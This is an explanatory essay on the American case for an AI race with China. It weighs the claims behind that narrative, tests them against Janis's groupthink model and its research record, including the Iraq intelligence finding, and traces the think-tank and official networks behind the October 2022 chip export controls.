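# Groupthink and Expert Networks in the American Case for an AI Race with China

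## What the racing consensus claims and who disputes it

Many American officials, AI executives and policy researchers believe that the United States is in a race with China to build the most powerful artificial intelligence, and that it has to win. The belief appears in both parties, and in arguments about bans on chip sales, about new power plants and against state regulation of AI companies. Critics say it spread through small, overlapping groups of company staff, researchers and officials who never tested it.

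Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts at nearly everything. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. Think tanks are research organisations that write policy analysis for officials and the public, usually funded by donors, foundations, companies or governments. Export controls are government rules that restrict foreign sales of goods such as advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in AI large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful AI first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance.

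Accounts usually start in July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Later that year, the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy cast China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) traces this shift into the Biden years and the export controls of October 2022. In 2024 the focus shifted to AGI. Influential essays argued that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation as evidence that the race narrative had taken hold. In January 2025 the Chinese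 company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's and far more efficient, and Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

In July 2025 the second Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan called for cutting red tape, revising federal safety frameworks and exporting American AI to every country willing to join an American alliance. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote its opening claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This claim is about market size, unlike the commission's claim about AGI. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and agreed with Xi Jinping to open a channel for handling AI incidents.

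### Five claims

The narrative contains at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. China's government is trying to reach AGI first.
2. Whoever arrives first gains lasting dominance.
3. The American lead is at risk.
4. Denying China chips and building faster makes the United States safer.
5. No agreement with Beijing is feasible.

The commission's recommendation makes little sense unless China is after AGI too, and some politicians go further. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who believes China "is doing everything it can to dominate AI globally". The best short case for the claim is that Chinese labs trail American ones by only months, and the Chinese state can direct companies when it sees a critical national interest. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the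 Brookings Institution, disagrees. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He says its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and drug research, and few of them treat AGI as the goal. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Good Chinese models are consistent with both views, since a country would want them for its factories as much as for a bid for AGI.

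The case for racing depends most on the second claim, because without it a few months' lead would matter about as much as it does in any other industry. Its defenders now base it on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If AI systems take over AI research, the first country to reach that point could make years' worth of progress before its rival gets there. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts Anthropic and many "tech hawks" on this side and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the other. Huang treats self-improvement as another step in normal development.

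The law professors Arbel and Tokson make the fullest short case against lasting dominance. They argue that AI knowledge spreads through published papers, poached staff, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without disclosing its methods, but DeepSeek had a similar model four months later because competitors had learned from the release itself where to look. A military lead, in their view, would become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or cripple the other side. They expect AI self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, where China is strong. They admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but attribute this to factories and know-how that are hard to copy.

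Much of this is persuasive about the AI industry up to now, but it is weaker on the case the hawks have in mind. OpenAI gave its hint by releasing a product, and a lab that kept a self-improving system to itself would reveal less. Arbel and Tokson also appeal to scaling laws, which describe the gains from extra computing power but don't show what happens once AI is improving the methods as well. The disagreement is over whether automated research would advance faster than its results leak out, and nobody has yet observed that.

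In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that AGI was near. The objection that AGI is too far off to plan for is now much weaker. Rhodium Group's analysts judge that full self-improvement, with models building their successors unaided, is not yet possible but may be close, and Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role that AI agents already have in AI engineering. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, thinks one can argue that a form of AGI already exists. The administration's vocabulary has changed too. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The progress of 2026 is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing is racing or how long a lead would last.

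On the third claim, officials describe the American lead as both large and in danger. Trump has said that the country leads "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States must keep its lead. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, estimates a much smaller lead. He puts the gap between the best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while Washington kept tightening controls. Edelman says the gap is three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask.

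Part of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. The gap in models is months, but Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, and Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. A lead can also grow again. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article for China's state-run Global Times, relays a CNBC report that scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap in models through 2027.

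The fourth claim joins two separable policies, denial and speed. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) support denial, arguing that Washington cannot claim to want to win while it protects loopholes for China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth supports speed, and has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Anthropic favours denial but wants limits on the pace of frontier development. Rhodium Group describes the hawks as reasoning that America can accept such limits only if controls slow China at the same time. Huang favours speed without denial because he thinks controls push China towards making its own chips and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

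Rhodium Group has roughly estimated how chip controls would affect the American lead in computing power. If Trump takes a transactional line and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the computing power installed in the United States would peak in 2027 at seven times what Chinese firms can use. By 2030 the ratio would fall to five if China's chip industry struggles, or three if it does well. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would be 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it would be 17 if the industry struggles or five if it does well. Enforcement therefore adds much more to the American lead if Chinese chipmaking struggles than if it succeeds, and Huang argues that controls help it succeed. Chan partly agrees. He thinks the controls are slowing Chinese labs now but also giving Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

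Rendall and colleagues make a separate case against speed. They see three dangers in racing. The United States might lose the race it had started. A rival that feared the other side would gain a decisive advantage might strike first or panic in a crisis. Finally, either country might cut corners to stay ahead and lose control of the AI itself.

Few people defend the fifth claim at length; it mostly serves as a premise. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a warning that assumes China would not pause too. The serious argument for the claim is that an agreement neither side can check is worth little. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, supply part of this argument when they observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Drexel, of the conservative Hudson Institute, finds most proposals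 for cooperation naive but notes that a nuclear deal with Moscow also looked fanciful early in the Cold War.

Events have already disproved the broadest version of the claim, that no AI agreement with China is feasible. After the September agreement on AI incidents, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and settled on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But Bessent insisted, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. Neither government has agreed to slow the development of its most powerful models, so the claim survives in a narrower form, that no agreement restraining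 the race itself is feasible.

### What each camp means by winning

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the United States and China are rivals, and even Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. The disagreement is about the purpose of the rivalry.

| Camp | What winning means | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: Biden officials, Anthropic | Keeping China well behind at the frontier | Deny them |
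| Worldwide sales: David Sacks, Howard Lutnick, Nvidia | Most of the world runs on American technology | Sell some, to keep China dependent |
| Several races: Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre | Using AI better across the army, economy and world market, without a disaster | Strict controls |
| Pause or cooperation: Arbel and Tokson, Rendall and colleagues, Graylin | Safe and useful AI, with shared risks under control | Graylin would limit controls to military and mass-casualty uses |

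The split between containment and sales became public fairly recently. When the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. Within months the government had let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with the Biden-era rules, after Huang lobbied Trump in person. Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined victory by market share, saying "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offence and told companies not to buy the chips. The Action Plan includes both camps' aims, promising to spread American AI across the world and to stop adversaries from using American innovations.

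Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Mitre, of the RAND Corporation, dispute that the AI race has a single finish line. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to spread it through the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. They consider the American lead in the first narrow and perhaps not decisive, and the American position in the others worse. They want strict export controls but also narrow cooperation with China, such as sharing information about AI incidents. They accept the third claim, doubt the second and reject the fifth, which is a good reason to check the claims one at a time.

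### Where policy stands in December 2026

The containment camp has gained ground since early November, helped by a scandal. Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board took him back 11 days later, citing input from senior levels of the US government. On 16 November, while he was away, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American computing power to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese customers must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences. Such rentals had supplied as much as a quarter of Chinese companies'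 computing power, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026).

The administration remains divided. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although Commerce published it under its name. Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence, though Bessent says it has ordered few.

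Congress is close to going further. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that one of them would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package. Rhodium Group expects a muddle between the two camps' policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers keeps shifting.

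### Four explanations

Perhaps so many people in Washington talk about an AI race with China because they are right. If so, people who worked independently, with different information, should have reached similar conclusions, and the five claims should stand up to evidence that their supporters did not choose.

Critics of the racing consensus accuse its supporters of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a close group's drive for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of alternatives. Evidence of groupthink would include premises nobody examined, doubts people kept to themselves, and a habit of ignoring outsiders who knew China better.

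A third explanation is self-interest. Graylin observes that the loudest proponents of the decisive-advantage thesis are AI labs and their investors, who gain from lighter regulation and more public money. Edelman thinks people in Washington use the race largely to justify policies they already wanted. If they are right, positions should shift with revenue. Nvidia's position fits that pattern easily. Anthropic's support for limits on its own speed fits less well, though controls that hold back Chinese competitors are consistent with its interests.

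There may also be less consensus than there appears to be. Drexel finds that American leaders seldom say what they expect an AI lead to achieve, and people who all favor "winning" might disagree if they defined it. The public dispute over chip sales is evidence for this. It is also some evidence against groupthink, since a group that had silenced its doubters would not be arguing in public. But people who disagree about which chips to sell can still share a premise that none of them has checked.

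## Using Janis's groupthink model as a test

Irving Janis used "groupthink" to mean a specific chain of causes and effects, with signs that an investigator can find to be present or absent. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word, which often just means agreement that the speaker dislikes. His model is a fair starting point for judging whether the racing consensus is groupthink, but only if its signs distinguish groupthink from agreement for good reasons. Research since the 1970s suggests that only some of them do.

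### Janis's model and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 a CIA-organised brigade of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within three days. President Kennedy's advisers, some of the ablest people in American government, had gone along with the plan. Janis's *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article that introduced his theory, blames the way they behaved as a group. Janis thought close teams under stress mostly slid into groupthink without intending to. Its victims become less critical of the group's ideas even in their own minds, unlike people who keep quiet for fear of punishment but still have doubts.

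Janis developed the theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. In *Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review, Aldag and Fuller (1993) describe it as a chain in which seven conditions make members seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. These symptoms lead to seven defects in decision-making, which make success unlikely.

Janis considered cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group, necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. Four more conditions are organisational faults. The group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, and its members share a background and an ideology. The remaining two concern the situation. Members face a serious outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma have temporarily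 lowered their self-esteem.

The eight symptoms fall into three types, and Janis illustrated most of them from the Bay of Pigs.

In two of the symptoms, a group overestimates itself. Kennedy's circle had an illusion of invulnerability. They thought they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan had begun to leak. They also believed in their own inherent morality. When Senator J. William Fulbright spoke about his misgivings at a meeting Kennedy had invited him to, the president moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

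Another two symptoms are forms of closed-mindedness. Members stereotyped the enemy, believing that Castro's air force was too weak to survive a surprise attack by obsolete bombers and that Castro was not smart enough to stop an uprising. They also rationalised warnings away together. Janis's clearest example is from 1964, when some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring the North Vietnamese to talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would.

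The last four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, wrote Kennedy a memo strongly objecting to the invasion but censored himself in the meetings. Such silence fed an illusion of unanimity, although Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara were making widely different assumptions about the plan. Doubters also faced direct pressure. Kennedy let the CIA's men rebut each doubt on the spot, and at the most crucial meeting he asked everyone except Schlesinger for a vote. Some members acted as "mindguards", Janis's word for people who shield the group from unwelcome information. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push his objections any further. Rusk failed to pass on the strong objections of three officials outside the group.

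A group affected by groupthink considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It seeks little information, favours whatever supports its choice, and makes no plans for failure.

Janis compared the invasion with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when mostly the same men had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, brought in outside experts and had the advisers argue in subgroups. They compared an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade at length, and chose the blockade. The comparison is a good one because the people barely changed and the threat was far greater, so neither new people nor a smaller threat can easily explain why the second discussions went better.

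*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who split the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. It then deliberated carefully about which military response to make. The American dispute over chip sales may be a second decision of this kind.

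### How the model has fared

The last step in Janis's model, from careless deliberation to bad results, has fairly good support. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for Janis's seven defects in presidential decisions during 19 crises, and outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out. Crises with more defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, showed that the 1987 study's sources were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

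Schafer and Crichlow (2002) later reached a similar result using different cases in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. The group's structure and its handling of information were both significantly related to the outcomes. Stress and shortage of time mattered very little.

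These results support Janis's advice on procedure more than his psychological explanation. Officials can also skip the alternatives because they are in a hurry or because the president has already decided, and the defects would look the same as those caused by groupthink.

Group cohesion, which Janis thought was the most important cause of groupthink, has predicted it poorly. McCauley found that all eight of the decisions he examined, including the two good ones, came from cohesive groups facing an outside threat, so neither condition distinguished the good decisions from the bad ones. Aldag and Fuller tallied his results for the other six conditions on his list. Across the six groupthink decisions, those conditions were present 21 times and absent 15 times, and without Watergate they were present and absent equally often. In the two good decisions, they were present five times and absent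 seven. The conditions were somewhat more common in the groupthink decisions, as Janis's model predicts, but the sample is very small.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt in 1992, using a standard set of descriptions to record how historians had portrayed the groups in ten cases. They compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful deliberation, and their classification matched Janis's in all seven of his cases. When they tested the links in his model, faults in organisation and procedure strongly predicted the pursuit of agreement, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted defects in decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to the pursuit of agreement. Esser considers this the most rigorous of the historical studies, though it relied on historians who knew how each case had turned out.

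Laboratory experiments give similar results. Esser reviewed 11 in which students made group decisions and researchers varied how friendly the groups were or what kind of leader they had. Friendliness had weak or inconsistent effects, and in one experiment members of less cohesive groups held back more information. But leaders who announced their view early tended to narrow the discussion, and sloppy procedures also seemed to do harm. Aldag and Fuller think the leadership result is partly true by definition, since a leader who discourages discussion of alternatives will get less of it. They also point out that no experimenter had used real officials or managers.

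The symptoms are harder to measure, because most of them are private beliefs or things people do when nobody is watching. By 1998 only two studies had used questionnaires to measure all eight. One asked 284 people five questions about each symptom. Answers about the same symptom should have been consistent with each other, but their consistency ranged from only 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the other study the answers fell into four clusters, so Janis's eight symptoms may really be three or four.

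In 1979, Tetlock tested part of Janis's model by analysing leaders' public statements in three of Janis's groupthink cases and two cases he considered good decision-making. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and spoke more positively about their own side, but they did not speak significantly more negatively about the Communist states. Tetlock suspected that public statements were not a sensitive enough measure to show a difference. Outsiders have to judge AI policy mostly from public statements, so harsh language about Beijing is poor evidence of groupthink.

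Some critics think Janis misread his main case. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) introduces a journal issue in which Roderick Kramer argued that the wish to keep political power may have driven the decisions Janis studied. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs released after Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, including damage to their reputations. Someone who votes for a chip ban because he fears looking soft on China is making a similar calculation, and may have examined the race narrative closely and privately rejected it.

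In 2005, the social psychologist Robert Baron made almost the opposite criticism, arguing that the symptoms are far more widespread than Janis thought and appear in ordinary groups that face no crisis and aren't especially close-knit. If so, the symptoms would be easy to find in AI policy circles, and finding them would be little evidence that those circles were worse than any others.

Defenders and critics also disagree about how much of the model must be present. Janis wrote in 1989 that an investigator needed to find "practically all" of the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. Aldag and Fuller apply this standard and conclude that nobody had fully tested the model or obtained results that all fitted it. Esser replies that groupthink is more like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise without every symptom. A group with no enemy, for example, could show groupthink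 without stereotyping one. Turner and Pratkanis found no published evidence that groupthink requires all the conditions at once, or even that it gets worse as more of them are present. They think the evidence fits a looser reading, in which the effects depend on the particular conditions in each case.

Esser's flexibility is sensible but makes the theory hard to refute. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an even looser reading in which groupthink just means conformity, and notes that the word then adds nothing. Esser concluded in 1998 that it was "too early" to judge the theory. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, and found it ironic that so many people had accepted a theory about uncritical agreement on so little evidence.

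### The Iraq weapons finding

In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that groupthink had affected American intelligence on Iraq. The intelligence agencies had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March and found no such stockpiles or programme. *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, as saying that the agencies had suffered from "a collective 'groupthink'".

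The committee's staff read more than 20,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 160 people. They found that the agencies had told their collectors to locate Iraq's weapons, but never to find out whether Iraq had any. Analysts tended to treat sources who denied that the weapons existed as lying or ignorant, and sources who said they existed as valuable. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception.

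Officials had produced the estimate in under three weeks and skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later said that such experts would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The agencies had ways of challenging a consensus, such as red teams (separate groups assigned to attack an assessment), but did not use them on the question of whether the weapons existed.

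From this the committee identified four aspects of groupthink: few alternatives, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalisation. These mix Janis's symptoms with his defects and fall well short of "practically all". The committee did not show that the analysts were a cohesive group, or that a wish to agree had caused the mistakes. *Groupthink Viewed as Culprit in Move to War* (2004), in the Los Angeles Times, soon applied the label to the process leading to the decision to attack Iraq, though the committee had judged intelligence analysts rather than the president and his advisers.

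Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had written a post-mortem for the CIA on its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, accepted many of the committee's facts but doubted its diagnosis. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) writes that, taken literally, the groupthink finding "is simply incorrect". Groupthink happens in small, tightly knit groups, but much of the work on Iraq came from people working in relative isolation, and many of the groups involved were large, with shifting membership. Jervis allowed that the committee was using the word loosely, to mean general pressure to conform, and thought there was much truth in that. But analysts had argued openly over what Iraq's aluminium tubes and drones were for.

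Jervis also compared the failure with other cases, which the committee had not done. Intelligence services in other countries apparently also believed Iraq had the weapons, including services whose governments opposed the war, and pressure inside Washington can't explain that. The same American agencies resisted strong pressure from the administration on whether Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda. Jervis suspected that intelligence successes involve as much agreement as failures do, because people often agree when they have good reason to.

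Jervis thought the evidence, on balance, had suggested that the weapons existed, but not strongly enough to justify the certainty the agencies expressed. Saddam had built such weapons before, had lied about them and was obstructing inspectors. Analysts should have considered other explanations, but Jervis doubted that doing so would have changed the estimate.

The committee made a strong case that the agencies never tested their premise, but a much weaker case that this was because they wanted to agree. The same could easily be true of the race narrative. An investigator could show that nobody checked whether Beijing was seeking AGI without showing why, and that failure would still matter to anyone relying on the conclusion.

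### Applying the model to a community of hundreds

Jervis's objection applies more strongly to AI policy. Intelligence analysts at least worked for one government and endorsed one estimate. The people who accept some version of the race narrative include company executives, members of Congress, researchers and officials, many of whom have never met.

Much of Janis's mechanism is lost in a network of several hundred strangers. He was describing people who work closely together and would find open disagreement painful. A think-tank researcher in such a network has little camaraderie to protect. She may still worry about her funding or her next job, but those are incentives, which can influence someone even when they work alone.

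Silence is also harder to interpret. Schlesinger's silence was evidence of self-censorship because he had written down his objections, was in the room and could have spoken. Most people who work on AI policy have never published a view on whether China is racing for AGI. Some of them may be hiding doubts, and others may work on chip supply or electricity and have no opinion.

There is also no single decision to examine. The defects Janis describes are failures in how a group makes a decision, such as not listing some options or not revisiting risks. A community produces essays, testimony and conversation over several years, with no agenda or minutes. And opinions can converge for reasons that have little to do with group loyalty, as when people copy those who spoke first or like-minded people talk one another into a stronger view.

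Applying the test also requires deciding who belongs to the group, and that choice can determine the result. This happened even with Watergate. Bertram Raven, a psychologist, studied 12 people around President Nixon and found that they were not a close-knit group. Janis answered that the real decision-makers were five of the 12, and that those five were close-knit. In a community of hundreds, a critic can find consensus by including only people who agree, while a defender can find healthy debate by including Jensen Huang, David Sacks and the advocates of cooperation.

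A better approach is to look for small groups within the community that made identifiable decisions. Examples are the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, the officials who drafted the October 2022 export controls, and the policy team at a particular lab. Each had members, drafts and a deadline, so Janis's model can be applied to it. The model's questions about procedure have the best research behind them and are the easiest to answer from documents. If several such groups skipped the same check, the finding matters for the wider community even if the word "groupthink" doesn't fit that community.

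### Signs to look for in AI policy circles

The table lists Janis's seven conditions, then his eight symptoms. The last column contains an assessment of how well each would distinguish groupthink from ordinary agreement, based on the research above where available.

| Sign | Evidence that would show it | How well it separates groupthink from ordinary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Members have worked together for years and fear losing their place in the group | Poorly; good decisions come from close groups too |
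| Insulation | Drafts, invitations and citations leave out China specialists and critics | Fairly well in historical cases; the one laboratory study was mixed |
| Partial leadership | A funder, boss or senior official states the conclusion before the analysis begins | Well, though it overlaps with the defects it should predict |
| No methodical procedure | No record of rival options, outside review or written dissent | Well |
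| Similar members | Same employers, training and political outlook | Somewhat; experts in any technical field resemble one another |
| Threat with no better option in sight | Papers that offer only racing or surrender | Poorly; stress predicts little |
| Low self-esteem | A recent shock, such as DeepSeek's R1, that made members doubt their judgement | Unknown; hardly anyone has tested it |
| Illusion of invulnerability | Plans that take success for granted and ignore Chinese retaliation | Somewhat, if members had clear warnings |
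| Belief in own morality | Nobody discusses harm that an American lead could do | Somewhat; leaders in groupthink cases praised their own side more |
| Collective rationalisation | Members explain away each contrary fact, for instance by calling Chinese restraint a deception | Well, if they would also have counted the opposite fact as support |
| Stereotypes of the rival | Beijing appears as a single mind bent on domination, or as unable to innovate | Poorly; Tetlock found no significant difference |
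| Pressure on doubters | Critics lose invitations, access or funding after speaking | Somewhat; most groups press for agreement, but few punish evidence |
| Self-censorship | Anonymous answers or private memos contain doubts missing from public work | Well, according to Aldag and Fuller, but fear for a career can also cause it |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members overestimate how many colleagues agree with them | Probably well, if a private poll gives the true number |
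| Mindguards | Someone withheld a critical memo or kept a critic out of a meeting | Well, according to Aldag and Fuller, but rarely visible from outside |

The signs that outsiders can see most easily, such as shared employers, alarming language and a hostile picture of China, are mostly weak evidence of groupthink. Finding most of the stronger signs requires internal documents or confidential interviews. Critics who rely on published essays and speeches will therefore tend to collect many signs that prove little.

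The scoring also needs a comparison group. When Esser and a colleague went through the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, they found twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as didn't. They admitted that they had no comparison group and that any theory of poor decision-making might have fitted as well. Advocates of AI cooperation with China are a natural comparison for the racing consensus, because they also know one another, share funders and can be sure of their own good intentions. If they score as high in the table, the signs are common to policy communities and aren't special evidence against the people who want to race.

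People most often misuse the groupthink model by judging a group's deliberations from the result. Aldag and Fuller cite experiments in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that its discussions must have been bad. The historical cases don't support that inference. President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 was a disaster, yet Tetlock and colleagues found that the deliberations behind it did not match the groupthink pattern. McCauley judged that the first decision of the missile crisis did match it, yet the crisis ended peacefully.

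The AI race has no final result yet, so critics are more likely to substitute their own opinion for it. Someone convinced that racing is a mistake will easily conclude that its supporters can't have thought it through. Supporters can make the same error in reverse, and may well do so if the United States reaches superintelligence first and things go well. An investigator can guard against both errors by filling in the table before deciding whether the race narrative is true, and by writing down beforehand what would count as a careful process.

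## Mapping the ties between labs, funders, think tanks and officials

Critics say the race narrative spread through a small, overlapping circle. Much of the information about who worked with whom and who paid them is public. The October 2022 controls on chip sales to China are a good test of the claim because officials have since described how they designed them. Several of those officials did come from the same few institutions, but it is harder to establish whether this made them careless.

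### How to map a policy network

A network map shows people or organisations and the ties between them. An investigator has to decide whom to include before looking for ties. She could list everyone whose job gave them a say in the decision, but this requires a full roster and misses outside advisers. Or she could ask participants to name the people who mattered. This finds the advisers, but it favours people who are well known and well connected.

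A researcher mapping these networks needs a rule for what counts as a tie. Ties usually include a shared employer, a shared funder, a seat on the same commission or a jointly written paper, but these differ a good deal in strength. People who wrote a paper together have almost certainly discussed its subject, but they may never have met if their only link is that their employers took money from the same foundation. The researcher also needs to record when each tie began, since a tie formed after a decision can't have shaped it.

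Density is the number of tied pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs, and if seven of those are tied, the density is 70%. Density tends to fall as a group grows, because the number of possible pairs rises faster than the number of pairs who have worked together. Eight people make 28 possible pairs, and 20 people make 190. A density figure therefore means little without a comparison group of similar size, mapped by the same rules.

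### Where the October 2022 controls came from

The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that met thresholds for both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* gives these as 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal. The rules also restricted chip design software, chipmaking machines and parts for them. Earlier administrations had tried to keep American chips from China's military while allowing commercial sales. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, which kept getting them through shell companies.

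Two bodies outside the executive branch had worked on the idea. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

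The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025 about the history of the controls. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the commission, whose 750-page report in 2021 also recommended export controls on China. By that year all four had joined the Biden administration, where they and other CSET alumni took jobs at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

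They had instructions as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, who secured cooperation from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. A WIRED investigation reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the key work to several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan.

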